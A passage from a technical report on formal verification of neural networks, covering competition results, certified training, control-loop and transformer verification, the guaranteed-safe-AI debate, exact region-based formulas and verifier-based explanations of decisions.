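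SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, solved 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate methods are therefore mainly useful for proving that no counterexample exists.

The 94% success rate applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to neural networks in general. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Benchmark designers also adjust the difficulty, often by removing problems that are too easy. Because the benchmarks change from year to year, the totals do not measure progress. One of the organizers' ideas for future competitions is a fixed set of benchmarks that would make this possible.

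### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, but their 186 properties originally took from seconds to days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a time limit of 116 seconds per property.

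The difficulty of verification depends on how much the input can vary as well as on the size of the network, so these results do not mean that verifiers can handle any network up to the size of VGG-16. Some of the 18 VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary in an input of 150,528 values, so most of the ReLUs can be stable. An ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the space of possible encounters between two aircraft, and many more ReLUs change state within that region.

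Other benchmarks with large networks also have small regions or few inputs. The MetaRoom networks, with up to 7.4 million parameters, recognize objects in a room while the camera moves, but a typical property covers a camera movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre. The networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Four of the leading tools solved all 32 instances in this benchmark.

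Even a tiny network can be hard to verify. In one benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable across a whole region of flight states. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, proved none.

The Relusplitter benchmark shows even more directly that the difficulty is not in the function itself. Its designers take a network and a property and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. They do this by making stable ReLUs unstable. To see how this is possible, suppose that z always lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU(z) is just z. The same value can also be written as

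z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both ReLUs on the right are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the right-hand side any value from 1.5 to 2.5, although its true value is 2. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances and PyRAT solved 94.

Size still matters for memory use, because a verifier has to store bounds for every layer, often for many subproblems at once. These bounds can exhaust the memory of a graphics processor, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several.

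### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by computing bounds during training as well as afterward. For each training image, the program works out interval bounds on the scores over the whole allowed region. It penalizes any wrong label that the bounds fail to rule out, and adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. Methods differ in how much they emphasize this penalty relative to ordinary examples and attacks.

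This tends to reduce accuracy. Interval bounds can be very loose, as they were for the small network, and training that penalizes a loose bound shrinks the weights even where the network already behaves correctly. Some of the network's capacity then goes into tightening the bounds instead of classifying images.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way for the competition and used α,β-CROWN to check each on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and the verifier also proves robust.

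| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

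Good image classifiers with ordinary training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they also have different architectures, so certified training may not account for the whole gap. In a cleaner comparison between the two radii, CNN-7's standard accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) falls from 83.54% at 2/255 to 57.19% at 8/255. At the larger radius, where changes are still hard for a person to see, the verifier can guarantee correct results for only about a third of all the images.

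The verifier hit its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5%. These tasks took roughly 35 days of computing time and produced no answer. They also make it hard to compare networks. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If both networks were robust on every task that timed out, the wide one would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%, so either network could be the more robust one.

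The competition used 60 properties of these networks and deliberately overrepresented the hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

### Networks in a control loop

The properties discussed so far concern a single run of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly. It reads the state of a vehicle, chooses an action, then reads the new state. The property to verify covers the whole trajectory, for example that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, so a verifier has to analyze the equations of motion together with the network.

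The usual method, forward reachability, starts with the set of possible initial states and, at each step, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. Any overestimate in one step carries over to the next. If each step made the set 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. This is difficult because it requires reasoning through the network from output to input. Disturbances such as wind complicate it further, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. To show that a system avoids danger, the verifier needs a set that includes every state that *may* lead to an unsafe one, even if it also includes some that cannot. To show that the system reaches a goal, it needs a set that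 includes only states that *must* lead there, even if it misses some. Their algorithm combines forward and backward analysis, and they report that it improves on forward analysis alone.

An annual event called ARCH-COMP compares tools for such systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one of the easier problems, a car follows another that brakes suddenly, and the tool has to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools did this in under four seconds.

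The drone benchmark is harder. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 units, and the drone has to rise and be within a narrow band around a given height after five seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops, had to divide the set of initial states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only when the ranges of initial positions and speeds were a hundred times narrower.

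No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark. The motion is linear and the controller has only two hidden layers, but the safety condition, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft, is nonlinear in the position and velocity coordinates. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's set of reachable states grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of initial speeds.

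The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. How a controller was trained made a larger difference. In one benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, using either an ordinary controller or one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

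### Transformers and language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, which is hard to verify even at small sizes. Its central operation, attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes them through exponentials. The result is not piecewise linear, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program. A verifier has to bound these operations with further relaxations, whose errors add up. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

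One VNN-COMP benchmark uses two small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. They have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. With a perturbation radius of 1/255 and 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proving all 200. That result needs independent confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

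One way around the problem is to verify a small network attached to a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses 30 numbers to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing reworded versions of the sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties and found 662 of them false. The proofs cover only the classifier, and they do not apply if the language model turns a new rewording into numbers outside the box.

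The largest complete language model in recent work is OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that small changes to the numbers representing a text do not change GPT-2's most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The method first compares this token with the 20 highest-scoring ones. It then calculates a limit on how much the scores of all the others can change, so that the result covers the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In one test with 50 texts, the method's results matched those of a search for counterexamples on 25. It gave no guarantee on the other 25 because its limit on the remaining tokens was too loose.

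This guarantee covers one token after one text. In longer answers, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, which creates a loop like the one in a control system. Changing the wording also differs from making small changes to the numbers. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible versions, there are nearly ten million sentences to cover.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) handle rewording by enclosing the numerical representations of each word's synonyms in a region. Their models have up to about two billion parameters, but they verify one layer at a time because current tools cannot carry the region through a whole model. For each layer, they build a new region from values observed on altered sentences. The proof is valid for that region, but nobody has proved that the region contains everything the earlier layers could produce.

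A more basic obstacle is that the property to be verified is sometimes false. In their experiments, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases, where a better verifier would not help.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solvers and relaxation-based methods still apply only to small networks, but expects that individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become provable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a rigorous bound on how often a model produces a rare unsafe output. Such a bound could be useful for a chatbot, but it allows some failures and does not cover an attacker who searches for the inputs that cause them.

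### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to get guarantees for much more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

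Andrew Dickson objected in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published the same year. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the most serious threats, no adequate model exists. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body and measurements of its state that nobody can make. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

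Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to its critics in early 2025 that the approach does not depend on verifying a large neural network directly. Ammann said a powerful AI could instead design something more limited and easier to verify, such as a controller for one task.

This would avoid having to prove properties of language models, but the ARCH-COMP results show how hard the remaining problem is. The world model there is a short list of equations that everyone accepts, the specification fits on a few lines, and the controllers are tiny, yet the tools still cannot prove that the docking spacecraft is safe. Better tools may change this, and Vibecheck is evidence that AI can now help build them quickly. But Dickson's main objection concerns the world model, and a faster verifier does not make a model of biology more accurate.

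## Can a trained network be rewritten as an explicit formula?

Every ReLU network equals a finite list of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of inputs. One can use this list to answer many questions left open by a verifier, which checks one property at a time, but the list's length makes this difficult.

### The small network in four pieces

The small network's ReLUs change state where a = 0 and where b = 0. The first equation, x1 + x2 = 1, describes the diagonal of the square from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The second, x1 = x2, describes the other diagonal. Together they cut the square into four triangles that meet at (0.5, 0.5). These are the four cases from the exact star-set analysis, now with their location in the square:

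| Triangle | Conditions | Active ReLUs | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | both | 2x1 − 1 |
| Top | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | a only | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| Bottom | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | b only | x1 − x2 |
| Left | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | none | 0 |

This table is the explicit form of the network on the square. It makes the property y ≤ 1.2 easy to prove, because a linear formula on a triangle is largest at a corner. The four triangles share five corners, so five evaluations are enough. The output is 0 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so y never exceeds 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use the same argument in *SyReNN* for piecewise-linear networks in general. If the allowed outputs form a convex set with flat sides, checking the corners of every region shows whether the property holds.

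The method also finds the spike that 10,201 grid tests missed. The spiked network's three extra ReLUs add vertical creases at x1 = 0.502, 0.505 and 0.508, which gives 13 regions with 17 corners. At one corner, (0.505, 0), the output is 3.505.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the general derivation, which starts by fixing an activation pattern. In the first layer, the input to each ReLU is already a linear formula in the network's inputs. Active ReLUs pass their formula on and inactive ones output zero, so the second layer also receives linear formulas. The same holds for every later layer, so the network's output is a linear formula too. The pattern also fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, which gives one linear inequality per ReLU. The inputs that satisfy all the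 inequalities form a convex region with flat sides. If no input satisfies them all, the pattern never occurs.

A second layer makes the picture more complicated. Suppose the small network feeds y into another ReLU, ReLU(y − 0.5), which is positive exactly when the alarm goes off. Its crease lies where y = 0.5:

- x1 = 0.75 in the right triangle
- x1 + x2 = 1.5 in the top triangle
- x1 − x2 = 0.5 in the bottom triangle

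The left triangle has no crease, since y is 0 there. The three segments join into a single line that bends where it crosses a diagonal. This line cuts three triangles in two, so there are seven regions in total. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call such creases bent hyperplanes in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The crease of a ReLU in a later layer can bend only where it meets a crease from an earlier layer.

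The new output is 0 on four of the seven regions, so the graph has only four flat pieces, one of which covers those four regions. Some papers define linear regions as these flat pieces. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) count activation patterns instead, as this report does, and note that the two definitions differ only in a few degenerate cases.

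### Listing the regions

Hanin and Rolnick list regions by adding the ReLUs one at a time:

1. Start with the whole input region as a single piece and record its corners.
2. Take the next ReLU, working from the first layer to the last. On each piece its input is a linear formula. Evaluate that formula at every corner of the piece.
3. If no two corners have opposite signs, leave the piece whole. Otherwise cut it where the formula is zero.
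4. Repeat until no ReLUs remain.

For the small network, a is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so the first ReLU cuts the square into two triangles. The second ReLU cuts each triangle in two. The procedure skips patterns that cannot occur.

Serra and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer encoding, with a solver that continues past the first solution until it has found every pattern. They counted the regions of networks with 22 ReLUs in two hidden layers, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The median counting time was about 450,000 times as long with 19 ReLUs in the first layer and 3 in the second as with 1 in the first and 21 in the second.

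### How many regions there are

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N conceivable patterns, and so at most 2^N regions. With a single hidden layer and few inputs, the maximum is much lower. With two inputs, each ReLU contributes one straight crease, and N lines cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For N = 2 the maximum is four, which the small network reaches.

Depth raises the maximum dramatically. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this as folding, and a simple version of their construction uses one input and two ReLUs per layer:

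t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the interval in half. Whatever the next layer does to the folded interval happens twice in the original one, so each further copy of t doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten layers, with 20 ReLUs in all, produce 1,024 pieces, while 20 ReLUs in a single layer can produce at most 21. Thirty layers produce more than a billion.

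Training does not seem to find weights like these. The following figures are for networks with two inputs and 96 ReLUs:

| Network | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| Any arrangement, conceivable patterns | about 8 × 10^28 |
| One layer of 96, maximum | 4,657 |
| Three layers of 32, with weights chosen for folding | at least 34.7 million |
| Three layers of 32, with random starting weights | about 4,600 |

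The last row comes from an experiment by Hanin and Rolnick, and the others follow from the formulas of Montúfar and colleagues. Hanin and Rolnick then trained their networks to memorize random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help. The count never rose above a small multiple of its starting value. Their explanation is that a ReLU creates many regions only if its input crosses zero many times, which requires very large or carefully coordinated weights. They prove that, for random weights, the average number of regions in a cube of inputs grows at most like the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of input variables. Training could in principle break the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for trained networks is mainly experimental.

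The number of inputs matters most in this bound because it is the exponent. For N ReLUs and d inputs, the bound is roughly N^d/d! regions. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which gives about 20 billion regions. Storing the formulas for the five outputs in every region would take roughly 2.4 terabytes, compared with about 50 kilobytes for the network itself. For an image classifier with more inputs than ReLUs, this approximation no longer applies, and only the 2^N bound remains.

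### Partial lists: near the data and on slices

Including only regions that contain data can keep the list short. OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, computes the pattern of each training example and stores the formula and inequalities for each new pattern. In one test, a network with 22 ReLUs had about 4.2 million conceivable patterns, but its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions. Each stored formula is exact, and OpenBox can add another whenever an input falls outside the known regions.

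Such a list cannot prove a property, because a violation may lie in a region that contains no data. If the 10,201 grid points were the training set for the spiked network, OpenBox would miss all six regions that make up the spike.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool SyReNN instead lists every region on a line or a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. They applied it to eight slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space. Each slice fixes both aircraft's speeds and the other aircraft's heading, and lets the other aircraft's position vary. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 regions, close to the rough estimate of 45,000 for 300 ReLUs and two inputs. Each slice took 10 to 13 seconds on 16 processor cores. DeepPoly, a tool that computes bounds, took over two minutes to map the same slices in 10,000 cells, and its map was still imprecise.

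The exact map exposed faults in the network. Some areas of weak-turn advice contained pockets of strong-turn advice, and the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" was not symmetrical. Sotoudeh and Thakur then adjusted the weights to correct such faults over whole two-dimensional regions, for which it is enough to correct the corners.

Analyzing a network along a line is useful for checking integrated gradients, a popular method for scoring how much each input contributed to an output. The method averages the network's slope along a line from a baseline input to the input of interest. The line can be divided into pieces on which the slope is constant, so the average can be computed exactly as a finite sum. Comparing this exact value with the usual sampled estimates showed that the sampling was inadequate, and the method's official software changed as a result.

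A proof on a slice covers only that slice, which for ACAS Xu means one exact heading and one exact pair of speeds out of infinitely many. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher dimensions but found that tracking all the faces of the regions took too much work. SyReNN also computes with rounded numbers, so the corners of the regions may be slightly off unless the user repeats the calculation with exact fractions.

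### Decision trees

The table for the small network can also be written as a tree. The first question is whether x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the second is whether x1 ≥ x2, and each of the four leaves holds a formula. Any ReLU network can be converted in the same way, with one question per ReLU. Aytekin (2022) describes such trees for fully connected and convolutional networks and stresses that they are equivalent to the original networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward networks and notes that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

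Questions in these trees typically involve a weighted sum of all the inputs, unlike those in the trees people draw to explain a decision, and in later layers the weights depend on earlier answers. After impossible branches are removed, the tree has one leaf for each region, so it is as long as the list of regions. Aytekin reports some computational advantages for small networks. Controllers are a natural application because they often have few inputs, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) looks for compact trees for them. Research on the conversion continues, for example in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025).

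### Formulas in many-valued logic

A logical formula can be much shorter than a list of regions. The relevant logic is named after Jan Łukasiewicz, who introduced a third truth value in the 1920s. In its infinite-valued version, a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the connectives are arithmetic:

- "not x" is 1 − x
- "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1)
- "x or y" is min(1, x + y)

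In Łukasiewicz logic, "and" is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the formulas of this logic correspond to the continuous piecewise-linear functions with integer coefficients whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) uses this result to connect the logic to neural networks.

The small network is such a function. ReLU(a) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is "x1 and x2", while ReLU(b) = max(0, x1 − x2) is "x1 and not x2". Their sum never exceeds 1, so

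y = (x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x2)

In ordinary two-valued logic this simplifies to x1, and y equals x1 at the four corners of the square. The simplification fails between the corners. At (0.5, 0.5), for instance, x1 is 0.5 but y is 0.

Trained weights are rarely integers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, present an algorithm that extracts formulas from trained ReLU networks, and extend the correspondence between networks and formulas to richer logics that allow rational or real coefficients. A network can also be built from logical parts. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) studies networks in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the constants are chosen so that each unit computes a connective. This lets one read off the formula unit by unit, from the inputs to the output, but restricts what the units may compute.

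Depth can also make these formulas long. The folding function t uses its input twice, so writing ten nested copies as a single expression by substitution produces 1,024 occurrences of x. Naming the intermediate results avoids the repetition, but the resulting description is essentially the network again.

### Decision diagrams

Binarized networks allow only two values for each weight and each unit's output. If the inputs are also yes/no values, the network computes a Boolean function, and a program can compile it into a binary decision diagram. Such a diagram is a decision tree that tests one input at a time, with identical branches merged.

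Merging can save a great deal of space. Consider a unit that outputs "yes" if at least 51 of its 101 inputs are on. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 possible combinations of inputs, but the diagram only has to record how many inputs have been on and off so far, so it has 51 × 51 = 2,601 nodes. A program can count the combinations that lead to "yes" by working backwards through the nodes, visiting each one once.

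Converting a whole layer is harder because the diagram may have to track a separate count for each unit, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of units. The order in which the diagram tests the inputs also affects its size. Converting a diagram into a network is easier. According to *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks*, if a diagram's nodes are spread evenly over its levels, a network can simulate it with a number of units proportional to the number of nodes.

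### What becomes easy

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample. From the explicit form, as from exact star sets, one can describe all of them. For the small network, the property y ≤ 0.9 fails exactly where

- x1 > 0.95 in the right triangle,
- x1 + x2 > 1.9 in the top triangle, or
- x1 − x2 > 0.9 in the bottom triangle.

These three sets cover 5.25% of the square, so an engineer would know how common the failure is as well as where it occurs.

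The explicit form can also be used to compare two networks, such as the versions before and after an update. Overlaying their regions and subtracting the formulas shows where the outputs differ and by how much. Decision diagrams allow the same comparison for Boolean functions, and they can be used to count counterexamples exactly. For real-valued inputs, the count is replaced by a volume, which becomes hard to compute in high dimensions even for a single region.

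Rewriting a network as an explicit formula does not avoid the NP-completeness of verification. Given a list of the network's linear regions, solving a linear program for each region would settle any property, so a fast way to list the regions would also be a fast way to verify the network. Building an explicit formula is most worthwhile when a network has few inputs and people have many questions about it.

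### Exact but unreadable

Aytekin argues that equivalent trees make neural networks easier to understand. This is plausible for a network with two ReLUs, but a tree for one slice of ACAS Xu would have more than 30,000 leaves, and a tree for the whole network might have billions. Nobody could read a tree that large, even though every leaf would be correct.

Examining a single leaf does not help much either, because its formula may apply only to a tiny neighbourhood. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that, in networks with random starting weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In networks of only ten ReLUs, Chu and colleagues found that an image of clothing and its nearest neighbour had the same formula in only about half of the cases.

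The formulas can also be hard to interpret. In the same study, each formula assigned a weight to each of 784 pixels. A plain linear classifier trained to tell coats from pullovers had weights that highlighted recognizable parts, such as the collar, and classified 83.9% of test images correctly. The neural network reached 86.8%, but the weights in its formulas were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained a network with the same structure but constrained its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its formulas also highlighted the collar, and its accuracy was 86.7%. The formulas were exact for both networks, so the second network's were easier to read because of how it was trained. The next section discusses whether even a readable formula explains a network's behaviour.

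### Smooth activations

All of these piecewise-linear forms depend on ReLUs or similar functions. Many networks instead use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. Its graph contains no straight segments, so no finite list of linear pieces can reproduce it.

A smooth network still has an exact formula. If softplus, ln(1 + e^z), replaced both ReLUs in the small network, the result would be

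y = ln(1 + e^(x1 + x2 − 1)) + ln(1 + e^(x1 − x2))

This single formula covers the whole square without listing regions. But it is only the network's own equations written on one line, which would be very long for a large network. It also gives no way to reduce a question to a set of linear programs.

Straight segments can approximate a smooth function as closely as desired. For z between −8 and 8, 56 segments of equal width are enough to stay within 0.001 of the sigmoid, and 1,755 are enough to stay within one millionth. Each segment acts as an activation state, so the number of conceivable patterns grows much faster than with ReLUs, which have only two states. The result closely approximates the network, but a proof about it carries over to the original only if the verifier also accounts for the approximation error in every layer.

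## Does proving a property explain the network?

Proving that the small network never outputs more than 1.2 does not identify the network, because the same property holds for a network that always outputs 0, one that outputs x1, and many others. Someone who knew only this property could not work out what the network outputs at (0.9, 0.5) or how it computes that output.

### Three questions about a network

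People who ask for an explanation may have different questions in mind. For the small network, all of them have short answers:

- **Does a property hold?** Yes, y ≤ 1.2 holds for every input in the square.
- **Why did the network give this output?** At (0.9, 0.5), y is 0.8, so the alarm goes off. The value of x1 is reason enough, because when x1 is 0.9, y is at least 0.8 whatever x2 is.
- **How does the network compute its output?** It adds two ReLUs. Where both are active, the x2 in one cancels the −x2 in the other.

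Kwiatkowska and Zhang use "explainability" for the question of why a network made a particular prediction, and note that "interpretability" usually refers to how the model works.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The network that outputs x1 also sets off the alarm at (0.9, 0.5) because x1 is 0.9, but it contains no ReLUs. Even a complete description of the function would not show how the network computes it. The Relusplitter benchmark, for example, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with different ReLUs.

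A formula from a region list can be short and exact but still misleading about which inputs affect a decision. At (0.6, 0.5), both ReLUs are active and the formula is y = 2x1 − 1, which gives 0.2, so the alarm is silent. The formula does not include x2, but if x2 drops to 0, the input moves into another region, y rises to 0.6 and the alarm goes off.

Scores for each input variable can also mislead. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of about 0.65 and x2 about −0.45 at the same input. The scores add up to the output, 0.2, but do not show which changes would set off the alarm. Kwiatkowska and Zhang class such scores as heuristic estimates.

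### The specification problem

A proof covers only what somebody has stated as a property. Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its network detects every pedestrian. To state that property, it would have to define the set of all camera images that show a pedestrian, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values. If somebody could write a program that recognized exactly those images, the carmaker could install the program instead of the network. A second neural network could serve as the definition, but then somebody would have to prove that the second network recognizes every pedestrian.

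The requirement also depends on what is in the street, not only on the image. A person and a life-size poster of a person can produce the same pixels, but "pedestrian" is the right answer only for the person. No property of the network alone can express that difference.

Engineers therefore prove substitute properties, most commonly local robustness around labelled photographs. These proofs do not cover pedestrians whose images don't closely match one of the photographs pixel by pixel, or changes that look minor to a person but alter a few pixels a lot. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification from a red light to a green one. A proof of robustness to small changes in every pixel would not rule this out, because that one pixel changes by far more than the proof covers.

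The problem is smaller when the inputs are a few physical quantities. An ACAS Xu property can refer directly to distances, speeds and angles, although someone still has to identify all the properties that matter. The problem disappears when the task has a mathematical definition, such as finding the largest of four numbers.

### Explaining one decision with a verifier

Verification can help explain individual decisions, because "these features were enough to guarantee this output" is a property that can be checked. An abductive explanation of the decision at input x is a minimal set S of features such that every input x′ in the allowed region that agrees with x on S gets the same decision. Minimal means that removing any feature from S would break the guarantee.

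At (0.9, 0.5), the set containing only x1 is an abductive explanation. With x1 fixed at 0.9, y is 0.8 when x2 is between 0.1 and 0.9, and slightly higher outside that range, so the alarm always goes off. Fixing x2 at 0.5 is not enough, because y is 0 when x1 is 0. Other decisions depend on both inputs. At (0.6, 0), y is 0.6 and the alarm goes off, but raising x2 to 0.5 or lowering x1 to 0 turns it off.

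A minimal set is not always the smallest possible. Consider a rule that outputs "yes" if A is on, or if B and C are both on. When all three are on, A alone guarantees the "yes", and so do B and C together. Both sets are minimal, but only the first is a minimum explanation, meaning one with the fewest members.

For images, tools usually let the free pixels vary only within a radius ε, so the explanation depends on ε as well as on the decision. At (0.9, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, x1 is at least 0.8 and y is at least 0.6. The alarm goes off even when neither input is fixed, so the explanation is the empty set.

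A tool called VeriX finds these sets by calling a verifier repeatedly. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the basic procedure, which starts with every input fixed:

1. Let one more input vary, together with all the inputs already set free.
2. Ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same for all of these variations.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the input free. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, fix the input again for good.
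4. Repeat until every input has had its turn.

For the small network at (0.9, 0.5), suppose VeriX frees x2 first. The verifier proves that the alarm goes off for every value of x2, so x2 stays free. VeriX then frees x1 too, and the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0), so the explanation is x1. If no query times out, each input in the final set has a counterexample showing that it is needed.

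The order in which the tool tries the inputs can change the explanation. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs. VeriX's own order left an average of 737 pixels in the explanation, while the best order left 352. Explanations from either order guarantee the same decision, so an abductive explanation is a sufficient reason for the decision but not necessarily the only one.

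### How large are the explanations?

Calling the verifier once per pixel is slow. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tries to free many pixels with a single query and splits the group in half if that fails. A tool cannot test each pixel separately and then free all that passed. In the rule with A, B and C, for example, either A or B can vary alone without changing the "yes", but if both are off, the answer becomes "no".

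*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of the separate queries by using CROWN's linear bounds. It uses them to calculate the most that changing each input could reduce the bound on the network's margin. These reductions add up, so it is safe to free any group of inputs whose total reduction is less than the available margin. For the small network, a valid lower bound is y ≥ a + b = 2x1 − 1. At (0.9, 0.5), this bound is 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.3 above the alarm threshold. Freeing x2 doesn't reduce the bound, while freeing x1 could reduce it by up to 1.8, so FAME's rule would free x2 and keep x1.

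With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and its own list of costs. FAME frees the cheapest inputs first, recomputes tighter bounds and repeats. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+ on four image classifiers with about 20 ReLUs each:

| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
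| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations are minimal only with respect to its own approximate bounds, so an exact verifier can sometimes remove more pixels. On the convolutional digit network, a final run of VeriX+ reduced the average explanation from 122 to 114 pixels and brought the total time to 34 seconds.

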